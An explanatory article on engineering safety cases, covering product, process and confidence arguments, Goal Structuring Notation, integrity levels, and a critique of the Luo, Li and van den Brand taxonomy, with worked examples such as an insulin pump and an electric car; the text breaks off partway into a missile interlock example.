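# Product, process and confidence arguments: how claims of system safety are justified and classified

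## What a safety argument is and what it can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Authorities, especially in the United Kingdom, require one before they will certify a new defence, nuclear or rail system. Engineers write similar cases for other critical properties, such as security, and the general term is "assurance case".

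Safety engineers distinguish between product, process and confidence arguments. A product argument supports a claim about the system, such as that a train cannot move with its doors open. A process argument supports a claim about the work behind the system, such as that the software team followed a named standard. A confidence argument supports a claim about the safety argument itself, such as that the tests behind a conclusion are good enough to rely on. A developer can succeed with one kind and fail with another, so a reader of a safety case needs to know which kind is being used, and what further reasoning would be needed to get from, say, a well-run project to a safe machine.

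In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The theory dates from the 1990s, when Kelly and McDermid at the University of York, and Bishop and Bloomfield at the firm Adelard, drew on Toulmin's work on informal logic to make the argument an explicit part of the case. Few studies have tested whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues found mainly literature reviews, interviews and what they regard as detailed anecdotes from big projects. They take seriously the opposing view that putting the same effort into following detailed, prescriptive standards would do more good.

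### Hazard, risk, claim and evidence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). It defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In a particular system, a hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, such as an insulin pump infusing more insulin than the patient needs. Harm follows only if someone is exposed to the hazardous event and cannot escape its consequences.

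Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. In *Assurance of System Safety*, a survey of design and argument patterns, Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) report that under British and Australian regulations, among others, a system counts as safe once every relevant risk is at a tolerable level, where the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Claiming that a system is safe therefore means accepting some remaining risk and judging how much of it society will tolerate.

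A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is the record that supports it, such as a test report, a design analysis or field data. An argument connects the claim to the evidence. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, describes an argument as a series of connected claims meant to establish an overall claim, with each line of support ending in evidence. A folder of test reports is not a safety case, because nothing in it explains why those reports bear on safety.

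### An insulin pump in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for such arguments. Researchers at York began developing it in the early 1990s. A rectangle, called a goal, states a single claim as a full sentence. A parallelogram, called a strategy, describes the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it. A circle, called a solution, refers to an item of evidence. It makes no claim, so its text is a noun phrase, such as "Fault tree for hazard H1". Authors can also attach three other elements at the side. Context sets the scope or defines terms, an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification explains why the author thinks a claim or strategy is acceptable.

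Two kinds of arrow join these elements. SupportedBy arrows run from a goal down towards its evidence, and InContextOf arrows run out to the elements at the side. The diagram must not contain loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, works through the example of a hypothetical insulin pump. The top goal is "Insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use". The strategy beneath it is to argue separately about each credible hazard to the patient: hypoglycaemia (blood sugar that is too low), hyperglycaemia (too high), electric shock, infection, and allergic reaction to the pump's materials. Each hazard has its own goal, which states that the risk has been adequately mitigated. Hypoglycaemia is a condition of the patient, not the pump. The argument addresses the corresponding event in the pump,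 the delivery of excess insulin, one level further down.

Four context elements surround this top level:

- the pump's design documentation
- the list of credible hazards
- details of the types of patient and the environments of use
- definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use"

Hawkins and colleagues point out that if a hospital used the pump in an unplanned way, the safety argument might no longer hold, even though its claims had not changed.

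The diagram makes the argument easy to inspect, and so easier to dispute, but does not make it true. SCSC states that GSN documents an argument that somebody asserts, and that readers must judge for themselves whether the support is adequate.

### Deductive and inductive steps

The pump argument depends on the step from the five lower goals to the top one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish deductive steps from inductive ones. In a deductive step, the conclusion follows from the premises by logical necessity. An inductive step is meant only to show that the conclusion is probable or credible, given the premises.

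Write H1 to H5 for the five claims about hazards and S for the claim that the pump is adequately safe. As it stands, the step from H1–H5 to S is inductive. All five claims could be true of a pump whose battery burns the patient's skin, a sixth hazard that nobody listed. An author can make the step deductive by adding a premise:

W: if H1, H2, H3, H4 and H5 are all true, then S is true.

S now follows with certainty from the conjunction of the five claims by *modus ponens*, the rule that infers Q from "if P then Q" and P. The doubt has moved from the inference into W, where a reviewer can see it and ask what supports W.

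Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building assurance cases. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that all reasoning steps eventually be deductive, partly because any step that isn't gives reviewers a place to look for objections. Bloomfield and Rushby accept inductive steps during early development, and suggest that software tools could complete them with a dummy premise reading "something missing here".

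Some steps need no such help. Lower in the pump argument, Hawkins and colleagues divide infusions into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Every infusion is one or the other, so the division covers all cases by logic alone. But they note that the definition of "commanded" may be unsuitable if it doesn't settle how to classify an infusion that an attacker triggers over the pump's Bluetooth connection.

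Hawkins and colleagues state that inductive arguments typically dominate in safety cases, and their remarks on testing largely explain why. A software test can mislead because the test cases do not capture the safety requirements, because the tests cover too little of the program, or because the test oracle (the means of deciding whether an output is correct) is faulty. Testers may also depart from the procedure or test the wrong version, and the results may be corrupted before anyone analyses them. Passing tests therefore cannot prove that the software will behave correctly, however the argument is structured. Barrett and colleagues, who adopt Assurance 2.0, accept this. They treat the link from evidence to claim as inductive, and they call an argument sound when its deductive steps are valid and its inductive steps meet a credibility threshold set in advance.

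*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes traditional engineering as relying mainly on deductive logic, with the example "if all components are safe, the system is safe". The example somewhat undermines the description, because safe components make a safe system only given a further premise about how they behave together in their surroundings, and the support for that premise will usually be inductive. Gleirscher and Kugele mention a mobile robot that could kill someone without any component failing, because it lacks a function to stop early for moving obstacles.

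### Random and systematic faults

The kind of fault also affects what evidence can show. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, discusses the definitions in IEC 61508. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to its cause, and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation. Morgan finds the definition of random failure incomplete, citing stray photons that alter a bit in memory. Gleirscher and Kugele describe random faults more broadly, listing electromagnetic radiation as a source alongside ageing and degradation.

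In the pump, a motor wearing out is a random fault. A dose calculation that rounds wrongly for certain blood sugar readings is a systematic fault, and every pump running that software has it from the day of manufacture. A second motor helps because both motors are unlikely to fail at the same moment, but a second copy of the program gives the same wrong dose.

Software does not wear out, so its own faults are systematic. They exist before the software runs and cause a failure when particular input data activate them, as the standards note in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* explains. IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic. A program that fails on a given input will always fail on it, but if inputs arrive at random, the failures form a random process that one can study statistically. Some engineers conclude from the IEC 61508 classification that statistics have no place in the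 study of software, which *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects as a mistake.

### Standards and integrity levels

Three standards recur in the literature on safety arguments. IEC 61508 is the generic standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) is due to replace the 2010 edition, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026. ISO 26262 applies to electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles and, according to itemis' *ISO 26262 (Functional Safety for Road Vehicles)*, derives from IEC 61508. DO-178C covers airborne software. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-178C as one means, but not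 the only one, of complying with airworthiness regulations.

All three grade their requirements by integrity level, which sets how rigorous development must be according to the risk. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target limit on how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The target is an average probability of failure on demand for a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shut-off, and a frequency of failure per hour for one in frequent or continuous use.

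| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The lower bounds for SIL 4, such as one failure in 100,000 demands, limit what a developer may claim. They do not require a function to fail that often. The IEC considers them about the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

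In ISO 26262, automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D determine which of the standard's requirements apply. DO-178C has five design assurance levels (DALs), based on how a software failure would affect the whole system. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists level A for catastrophic failures.

The targets in the table are difficult to apply to software because, as IEC concedes, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. IEC 61508 nevertheless allows a developer who has met all its requirements to claim that the safety function achieves its target. This claim about how the finished system will behave is based largely on evidence about the developer's work.

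### Three forms of claim

Gleirscher and Kugele give a model sentence for each kind of argument, citing a 2016 taxonomy by Luo, Li and van den Brand for the classification. The claim of a product-based argument is "System S is free of hazard H". Engineers may construct such an argument during formal verification (a mathematical proof about a design), for example. The claim of a process-based argument, specifically a compliance argument, is "Development process of system S complies with standard X". The claim of a confidence argument, which is a kind of meta-argument, is "Argument A is sufficiently confident", meaning that argument A deserves sufficient confidence.

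An example of a product claim is "The insulin pump is free of the hazard of excess insulin." Hawkins and colleagues word their own goals more cautiously, in terms of adequate mitigation. This caution is justified because any device that holds insulin could in principle deliver too much, so "free of" can only mean that the remaining risk is acceptable.

"The development process of the insulin pump complies with IEC 61508" is a process claim because it is about what the developers did. An auditor could check much of it from plans, reviews and records without switching on a pump. A real manufacturer would more probably make the same kind of claim about a medical standard, because IEC 61508 does not serve as a basic safety standard for medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series.

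An example of a confidence claim is "The argument from the five hazards to the safety of the pump deserves sufficient confidence." Hawkins and colleagues attach such claims to individual links in the diagram, at marks they call assurance claim points. Support for the claim might include how the team compiled its list of hazards and who checked it.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A team may satisfy every clause of a standard and still ship the rounding error in the dose calculation, while a careless team may by luck produce a pump that never harms anyone. The confidence claim can also be false when the pump is safe. If the team listed the hazards in an afternoon and nobody reviewed the list, the argument would deserve little confidence even if the list happened to be complete.

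## The taxonomy of Luo, Li and van den Brand

Gleirscher and Kugele cite a classification from a short conference paper, *A Categorization of GSN-based Safety Cases and Patterns* (2016). Luo, Li and van den Brand, computer scientists at Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote it to help engineers find existing arguments to reuse. Building a safety case takes a lot of manual work, so engineers often copy text from an earlier project. Kelly and McDermid had pointed out in 1998 that engineers who do this may reuse an argument where it does not apply, lose track of its origin, or produce inconsistent documents.

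An argument pattern is a more disciplined means of reuse, a template with blanks to fill in for a particular system. An author could turn the top of the insulin pump argument into a pattern by replacing "insulin pump" and "routine use" with placeholders and marking the link to the hazard goals as repeatable. The next author could then add one goal for each hazard of a different device. Pattern authors usually add a table that describes the pattern's intent, motivation, applicability and implementation.

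By 2016 researchers had published many patterns, and finding a suitable one meant collecting and reading many of them. Luo and colleagues proposed sorting the patterns by the goal of the argument, so that an engineer with a particular safety requirement would need to search only one group.

Anyone who applies the 2016 taxonomy has to read and interpret a pattern's top claim, because the pattern's structure is not enough to classify it. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Denney and Pai's formal definition of a pattern as a directed hypergraph, a network where a single link can run from one node to several others. Labels on the network record the type of each node, its text and its blanks, how many times a link may repeat, and how many of the alternatives an author may choose. The same network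 could support a claim about a product or a process, depending on the text in the nodes.

### The categories

Luo and colleagues arrange their categories as a tree with two main branches:

- Safety argument
  - product safety argument
  - process safety argument
  - compliance safety argument
- Confidence argument
  - assurance argument for inference
  - assurance argument for context
  - assurance argument for solution

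The main division, between safety and confidence arguments, comes from the 2011 paper by Hawkins and colleagues that contains the insulin pump example. Luo and colleagues also cite work by Ayoub and colleagues and by Denney, Pai and Habli on constructing confidence arguments and evaluating uncertainty. They label the root of the tree "safety case", but the tree classifies arguments, and a complete safety case would normally contain several types of them.

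Luo, Li and van den Brand classify safety arguments by their top claim. In a product argument, this claim concerns the safety characteristics of a specific product. Their example is a pattern from Weaver's 2004 doctoral thesis for arguing that software's contributions to a system's hazards are acceptable. They regard the product argument as the crucial part of a complete safety case, with the other types built around it.

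In a process argument, the top claim concerns the quality of the development process, such as whether the tools and methods met the relevant safety requirements. The example here is a pattern from Ye's 2005 thesis on commercial off-the-shelf components, which a developer buys ready-made. The pattern supports the claim that the process of acquiring the component was acceptable, and divides that process into three phases:

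1. defining a reference component
2. establishing the criteria for evaluation and selection
3. carrying out the evaluation and selection

For both product and process arguments, Luo and colleagues drew on the ISO 26262 standard, a 2013 paper by Birch and colleagues on safety cases under that standard, and a 2006 paper by Habli and Kelly on the balance between process and product arguments in certification.

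A compliance argument has a top claim that explicitly refers to a standard or regulation. Luo, Li and van den Brand took this category from Kelly's 1999 thesis and a 2013 report from OPENCOSS, a research project on certification. The claim may be about the system or its development. Their example, "the hazard analysis process of system X complies with ISO 26262", also fits the definition of a process argument. They do not state a rule for such overlaps, but they evidently give priority to the mention of a standard.

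Confidence arguments differ by the step they support. In the pump example, an assurance argument for inference would show why dealing with the five hazards is enough to make the pump adequately safe. One for context would show why the list of credible hazards is appropriate and trustworthy, and one for solution would show why a particular fault tree is sufficient evidence for the claim above it.

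Luo and colleagues also describe safety arguments as "usually deterministic", without explaining the term. If they mean deductive, they disagree with Hawkins and colleagues, who found that inductive arguments typically dominate.

### Sorting 73 patterns

To validate the categories, Luo and colleagues applied them to patterns from eight publications. Five came from the University of York: the theses by Kelly, Weaver and Ye, a 2007 report by Alexander and colleagues on advanced control software, and a 2008 catalogue of software safety arguments by Hawkins and Kelly. The other three were a 2010 automotive catalogue by Palin and Habli, the OPENCOSS report, and a 2014 paper by Conmy and Bate on component-based software. The table shows how they classified the patterns.

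| Publication | Product | Process | Compliance | Confidence | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly (1999) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Weaver (2004) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Ye (2005) | 9 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Alexander and colleagues (2007) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Hawkins and Kelly (2008) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Palin and Habli (2010) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| OPENCOSS (2013) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
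| Conmy and Bate (2014) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 21 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 73 |

Both confidence patterns concern solutions, so the inference and context categories are empty. Luo and colleagues used "mixed" for patterns that contain more than one type of safety argument, but it is not a category in the tree.

Product and process patterns make up 86 per cent of the total, which limits how much the classification helps someone searching for a pattern. An engineer who needs a product pattern still has 42 to read. Luo, Li and van den Brand acknowledge that both categories may need subdividing. They did not test whether engineers found patterns faster with the classification, and left its use in industrial case studies for future work.

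Luo, Li and van den Brand give several reasons for the uneven distribution. Safety standards focus on either products or processes, so product and process arguments already cover part of what a compliance argument would contain. Confidence arguments were a new and less mature topic. For inference and context arguments, they suggest that people who write patterns already record their reasons in the ordinary elements of the diagram, which leaves the confidence argument implicit. They add that people seldom write patterns for these two types because the arguments themselves seldom appear, which comes close to restating the finding.

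The age of the sample probably explains more of the low count of confidence patterns than any of this does. Hawkins and colleagues proposed separating confidence arguments from safety arguments in 2011. Six of the eight publications in the table are older, and they supplied all but ten of the patterns. Their authors were not trying to write separate confidence arguments, although one of Ye's patterns fits the description. The low count is therefore weak evidence about how often engineers who know the distinction write confidence patterns.

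### Problems with the study

Luo and colleagues give two different counts for Ye's thesis. In the text they report nine product patterns, one process pattern and one confidence pattern, but in the table they enter eleven process patterns. Only eleven fits their total of 73, but they may have calculated that total from a faulty table. The three numbers in the text add up to eleven, so somebody may have typed Ye's total into the process column. If so, the study contains 63 patterns in total, of which only 11 are about process. Product patterns are the largest group in either case, with 58 per cent of 73 or 67 per cent of 63. The share of process patterns is less certain, at 29 or 17 per cent.

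If the figure of eleven is correct, more than half of the process patterns come from one thesis about bought-in components, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about process arguments in general.

The list of publications is inconsistent too. Luo and colleagues include the 2011 paper by Hawkins and colleagues among the eight sources listed in their text and omit Conmy and Bate, but their table and discussion of the results include Conmy and Bate and omit the 2011 paper. According to Odu and colleagues, the 2011 paper proposes patterns for showing that developers have identified and mitigated assurance deficits (gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence in an argument) and that any remaining deficits are acceptable. Counting those patterns would have made confidence arguments look less scarce.

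Some of the publications that Luo and colleagues used to derive their categories were also used for validation, although they describe the two groups as separate. The compliance category came from Kelly's thesis and the OPENCOSS report, as did all five compliance patterns in the table. The validation therefore offers no independent evidence that the category is useful for patterns by other people.

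Luo, Li and van den Brand acknowledge two limitations of their sample: they selected publications by number of citations, and most of the highly cited ones came from York. According to the table, the five York publications supplied 58 of the 73 patterns. The paper gives no minimum number of citations, and the Google Scholar counts in its bibliography range from 3 for Conmy and Bate to 295 for Kelly's thesis. Selecting by citations also favours older work, which has had longer to be cited.

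Luo, Li and van den Brand do not say how many people classified the patterns, or whether two people working separately would have agreed. This omission is serious because the method depends on interpreting the wording of a claim. In *From Conceptual Models to Safety Assurance* (2016), the summary of a doctoral thesis completed the same year, Luo observes that natural language makes it difficult to agree on what a safety claim means, and proposes a controlled language to reduce the ambiguity.

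Luo and colleagues classified patterns rather than safety cases, yet they conclude that most existing safety cases focus on product and process arguments. They assume that classifying a pattern also classifies the safety cases that engineers derive from it. This may not hold, because engineers can combine several patterns in one case, as Palin and Habli did for a car's start/stop system, and a process pattern can supply a small part of a case whose top claim is about the product.

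### From four types to three

Gleirscher and Kugele simplify the taxonomy by leaving out the division of confidence arguments into inference, context and solution, and by treating compliance as a special case of process in their three model sentences. In the 2016 tree, compliance has its own branch beside process, so their process sentence, "Development process of system S complies with standard X", would belong under compliance.

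The simplification works for that sentence because its subject is a development process. It would not work for "System S complies with standard X", which is a claim about the product. Later in their survey, Gleirscher and Kugele return to four types to label the argument patterns they reviewed, sometimes with two labels each. They label patterns for process compliance as both compliance and process, and patterns for product compliance as both compliance and product. In effect, they treat compliance as an additional property of arguments about a process or a product. They also label a pattern for predefined safety requirements as both compliance and confidence, which the 2016 tree does not allow because those two types are on different main branches.

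Gleirscher and Kugele's labels provide a rough check on those of Luo and colleagues. Luo and colleagues counted five patterns in Palin and Habli's automotive catalogue and classified four as product and one as process. Gleirscher and Kugele describe the same publication as containing a vehicle safety argument and 12 lower-level patterns. Among the entries that draw on it, they label six as process and one as product, and leave several without a type.

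The classifications of Hawkins and Kelly's patterns differ just as much. Luo and colleagues classified one pattern in the 2008 catalogue as product and four as process. Gleirscher and Kugele classified the patterns in a 2009 publication by Hawkins and Kelly, which also contains five, and labelled at least three as product, one as confidence and none as process. The two publications may not contain the same patterns, and the teams counted differently, so these comparisons cannot measure agreement precisely. But they suggest that informed readers can apply the definitions to similar material and reach very different results.

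### Follow-up work and later surveys

Luo and colleagues planned to make the classification deeper and more accurate. The next year, three of them and a new co-author, Khabbaz Saberi, worked on a different problem, how to review safety cases. *A systematic approach and tool support for GSN-based safety case assessment* (Luo, van den Brand and colleagues, 2017) presents a procedure in which the assessor prepares the review, checks the logic and structure of the argument, evaluates its quality, and records feedback for the developers to act on. The team built a prototype tool to support the procedure and tested the procedure in two industrial case studies. The article's abstract does not mention the 2016 categories.

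Other researchers have tried to make patterns easier to find. In *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue*, Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz collected 45 patterns from several sources, in a form that authors can fill in when they construct a case. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Overview of the Tiered Safety Argument Patterns* is part of another online catalogue, which compiles previously published patterns. Some of these still need updating to match the current GSN standard.

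Among surveys of argument patterns, Gleirscher and Kugele made the most direct use of the taxonomy. Odu and colleagues analysed 92 studies of assurance case patterns, published between January 2003 and October 2023, without adopting it. They grouped the studies' keywords into ten clusters, based on how often the keywords occurred together, and traced how the themes changed over time. One cluster includes "confidence arguments" along with formal methods and assurance deficits. They cite Gleirscher and Kugele's survey but not the 2016 paper.

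York had 65 authors in their sample, and the German research institute fortiss came second with 22. A broader selection of publications would probably still have drawn heavily on York's work. The most cited of the 92 studies was the 2011 paper by Hawkins and colleagues, with 206 citations by December 2023, up from the 63 that Luo and colleagues recorded. Researchers who separate safety arguments from confidence arguments are therefore more likely to have learned the distinction from that paper than from the taxonomy by Luo and colleagues, who borrowed it.

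## Product arguments: claims that the system is free of a hazard

The definition of a product argument restricts only its top claim, so an author could support "The insulin pump does not deliver excess insulin" entirely with claims about the programmers' training and the quality of the testing. Hawkins and colleagues, who devised the pump example, proposed a stricter rule that covers every claim in the argument.

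### A rule for every claim

Under this rule, each goal must be a claim about the system, its parts, or the properties of either, and must have a direct role in the causal chain that leads to a hazard. Authors may refer to test reports and other products of development only in solution or context elements. "The pump stops infusing when its flow sensor fails" could be a goal in the pump argument, because a failed sensor could lead to an overdose. "The testers were independent of the designers" belongs in a confidence argument, because it is a reason to trust the tests and plays no part in how excess insulin reaches a patient.

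The rule was a response to safety cases that had become too large and unfocused to review. Hawkins and colleagues blame a loose standard for what to include, which admitted anything that might be relevant to safety. Necessary claims were hard to find in so much material, and weak ones were easy to overlook.

Authors can break the rule without noticing. One example goal from Hawkins and colleagues, "Stress testing of component demonstrates that defined operating forces can be tolerated", is a claim about a test. A goal that follows the rule would be "The component tolerates the defined operating forces", with the test results as the solution beneath it. A reviewer who rejects the original goal might doubt either the component or the test, and the rule exists to separate these doubts.

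The rule also creates a difficulty, because the pump argument holds only for routine use, and whether nurses follow the hospital's procedures is not a property of the pump. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) tries to resolve this by putting such matters in a separate operational argument, attached to the main one at an "operational claim point". The operational argument relies on audits and the hospital's procedures for patients under medical supervision, and on training and regular follow-up for patients at home.

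### From a hazard to the evidence

In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) describe the work that precedes a product argument. Engineers first describe the system and its environment, then identify the hazards and record them in a log. They estimate the risk of each hazard from its likelihood and severity, define safety requirements that reduce the risk, and allocate those requirements to hardware and software components. Some requirements specify what a component must do, and others, called safety integrity requirements, limit how often it may fail to do it.

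Software cannot injure anyone directly, so engineers have to ask how it could contribute to a hazard of the whole system. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly's *Software Safety Arguments* gives the example of software that fails to lower an aircraft's undercarriage when the crew command it. The paper sorts such failures into three classes: missing or unrequested output, output that comes too early or too late, and output with the wrong value.

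An author can argue that a hazardous failure is absent, that it is sufficiently improbable, or that the system detects and handles it. If the failure is a late output, the author could support a claim of absence by analyzing the program's longest possible running time and how the computer schedules its tasks. To argue that late outputs are improbable, the author could combine testing with an analysis of the inputs the system is likely to receive. To argue that the system handles them, the author could cite a watchdog timer, which intervenes when the program does not respond in time, and evidence that late outputs are rare enough to tolerate. The claim that a system is free of a hazard is therefore much stronger in some product arguments than in others.

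Alongside claims about hazards, Weaver and colleagues include claims that the safety requirements are valid and that developers have traced them through every stage of the work. Under the strict rule, these two claims would belong in a confidence argument because they are about requirements and records.

*Combining Software Evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, gives the example of a control system for an industrial press that could trap an operator's hand. One goal is that the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails. The evidence is a fault tree, which traces the combinations of events that could cause the accident, and tests aimed at the hazard. Components do fail, so this goal alone would not reassure an operator. Another goal is that the control system halts the press and sounds a klaxon after any single component failure. If both goals are met, the press can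 close unintentionally only after at least two failures.

The choice of evidence depends on the claim. In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly compare four types of evidence. The table gives their assessment for the claim that software always provides a required output.

| Type of evidence | What it can contribute | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
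| Testing | Shows that each test case produces the required output | The test cases may not trigger every possible output |
| Analysis | Shows that inputs always lead to the expected output | Depends on an accurate model and correct assumptions about hardware |
| Review | Checks for errors in the design or code that would affect the output | Is subjective, and cannot directly show that the software meets the requirement |
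| Field experience | Identifies errors that occur in use | May not expose every relevant error, and the new environment may differ |

Analysis includes formal proof, which can cover every input, but only for a model of the system. Hawkins and Kelly recommend combining types of evidence, provided that each can show something the others cannot. A second set of tests that misses the same faults as the first would add little.

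### An electric car among pedestrians

*Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2013) works through a product argument for the propulsion system of an electric car. When the driver presses the accelerator pedal, a sensor sends a controller a signal showing how far the pedal has moved. The controller sends a request for torque (turning force) to an inverter, which draws energy from the battery to power the motor. The motor drives the rear wheels through the transmission.

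The hazardous event is "Unintended vehicle acceleration during a low speed manoeuvre amongst pedestrians". Under ISO 26262, engineers rate such an event on three scales:

- Exposure (E) is the probability of being in the situation where the event would be dangerous. Birch and colleagues rate it E3, medium probability.
- Severity (S) is the extent of the harm. Their rating is S2, severe and life-threatening injuries that the victim will probably survive.
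- Controllability (C) is the ability of the people at risk to avoid the harm. Their rating is C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable.

Together these ratings give ASIL B, the second lowest level.

The next step is a safety goal that the car's forward acceleration must not exceed what the driver has demanded by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. An assessor could reasonably ask why a car that meets this goal is safe enough, since it may still accelerate when the driver does not want it to.

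Birch and colleagues argue that if the unintended acceleration stays below the threshold, the driver can slow down and stop before hitting a pedestrian. An engineer who reassessed the remaining acceleration would then no longer rate its controllability as C3. Such arguments are typically meant to reach C0, "controllable in general", where ISO 26262 requires no specific safety measures and treats the risk as reasonable.

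The argument continues with the design. Birch and colleagues assert that the propulsion system can violate the goal in only one way, by delivering too much torque to the transmission. Three checks look for faults that could cause this:

1. The controller compares the readings of two independent sensors on the pedal.
2. The controller compares its final torque request with the position of the pedal.
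3. The inverter compares the power it supplies to the motor with the controller's request.

When a check finds an error, the electronics limit the output to a fixed value low enough to keep the excess acceleration below the threshold in the goal. The causal chain runs from a fault to excess torque, then to excess acceleration, then to a collision. The checks and the limit break the chain in the middle, and the driver's ability to stop breaks it near the end.

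The one-second allowance gives the system time to detect a fault, but the goal as worded does not limit acceleration during that second. An excess of 4 m/s² lasting 0.9 seconds would satisfy the goal and add about 13 km/h to the car's speed, a large increase near a pedestrian. The goal also permits an excess of up to 1.5 m/s² indefinitely. If a driver took 1.5 seconds to brake, that excess would add about 8 km/h to the car's speed before braking began. The argument therefore needs evidence that drivers can cope with both the initial burst and the weaker acceleration that may follow.

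Such evidence is partly about people, who are not part of the propulsion system. Someone applying the strict rule of Hawkins and colleagues literally might exclude it, even though the driver's reaction is plainly part of the causal chain. It is sensible to treat controllability as a property of the car when driven by its intended drivers.

In the second and third checks, the controller and the inverter each check their own output, so a fault that corrupts the output might also disable the check. Engineers would need to rule out such faults in the technical design, the hardware and the software. Birch and colleagues develop the argument only as far as the general safety concept, and state that a complete version would have to continue down to those levels.

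### Reasoning that ISO 26262 leaves unwritten

Every system that complies with ISO 26262 shares the outline of this argument. Birch and colleagues describe it as a hierarchy with four levels:

1. safety goals for the vehicle in its environment
2. functional safety requirements for the vehicle and its systems
3. technical safety requirements for the electrical and electronic system
4. requirements for individual hardware and software components

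Developers produce prescribed documents as evidence at each level, using methods that depend on the ASIL. Product claims concern the goals and requirements, while process claims concern the people, methods and tools involved in producing the documents. The standard requires a safety case but does not set out this argument, so readers have to infer it from the requirements.

Birch and colleagues see limited value in repeating the outline for each new car, since it is always the same. They want developers to explain why meeting the requirements at one level is enough to satisfy the level above. In the electric car, this means explaining why a limit of 1.5 m/s² protects pedestrians and why the three checks enforce the limit. No standard could supply these explanations, because they depend on the particular vehicle and its surroundings.

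A developer could arguably comply with the letter of ISO 26262 without any such explanation. The developer could simply set the safety goal that the car must not accelerate unintentionally among pedestrians, and assign it ASIL B. Birch and colleagues consider this naive because the only way it leaves to reduce the risk is to make the malfunction less probable. Engineers can also make the malfunction easier to control, reduce the harm it causes, or keep the vehicle out of situations where the malfunction is dangerous. For example, a system that detects a fault could limit the car's speed.

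In the experience of Birch and colleagues, this reasoning often exists only in the engineers' heads. A car manufacturer receives a long list of requirements and documents from a supplier and has to hold question-and-answer sessions to find out whether they achieve the safety goals. Early assessments under the standard were lengthy for the same reason. With a written argument, an assessor can challenge the safety goal before anyone has designed the system to meet it, when changes are still cheap.

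Most of the nine authors worked for car companies, suppliers or engineering consultancies, so they had seen many such assessments. They did not compare projects with and without written reasoning, and their case study uses a simplified version of a typical vehicle to protect commercial confidentiality. The case study is good evidence that engineers can write this kind of argument, but the only evidence for its benefits is the authors' professional judgement.

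A much larger product argument covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from its own beam. *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* (Joyce, Millet and colleagues, 2023) describes the case, which has more than 500 elements. The designers had little published guidance for such a system, so an argument from compliance with a standard would have had little support. Joyce and colleagues observe that an author can write a process argument with little or no understanding of the technical design, whereas a product argument requires an author who knows how the design controls the risk.

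They wrote the case more than a decade after their first reviews of the system, using eliminative argumentation, in which authors state possible doubts about each claim and then try to remove them. They found gaps in the public documentation but no previously unknown vulnerabilities. The system may have been sound, or it may be that authors who start from the experts' reasons for trusting a system tend to confirm them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) identifies confirmation bias and assurance after the fact as weaknesses of current practice, and proposes that authors look for ways a system may be unsafe.

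### Two interlocks on a missile

The product arguments for the car and the press mainly concern what the system does. Other product arguments must support a numerical claim. Habli and colleagues take an example from Weaver's work on a long-range air-to-air missile, whose software must help to prevent a premature launch. The requirement for this failure is 2 × 10⁻⁸. The design includes two interlock handlers, which are software components that help block a launch until the right conditions hold. Developers implement the two handlers differently.

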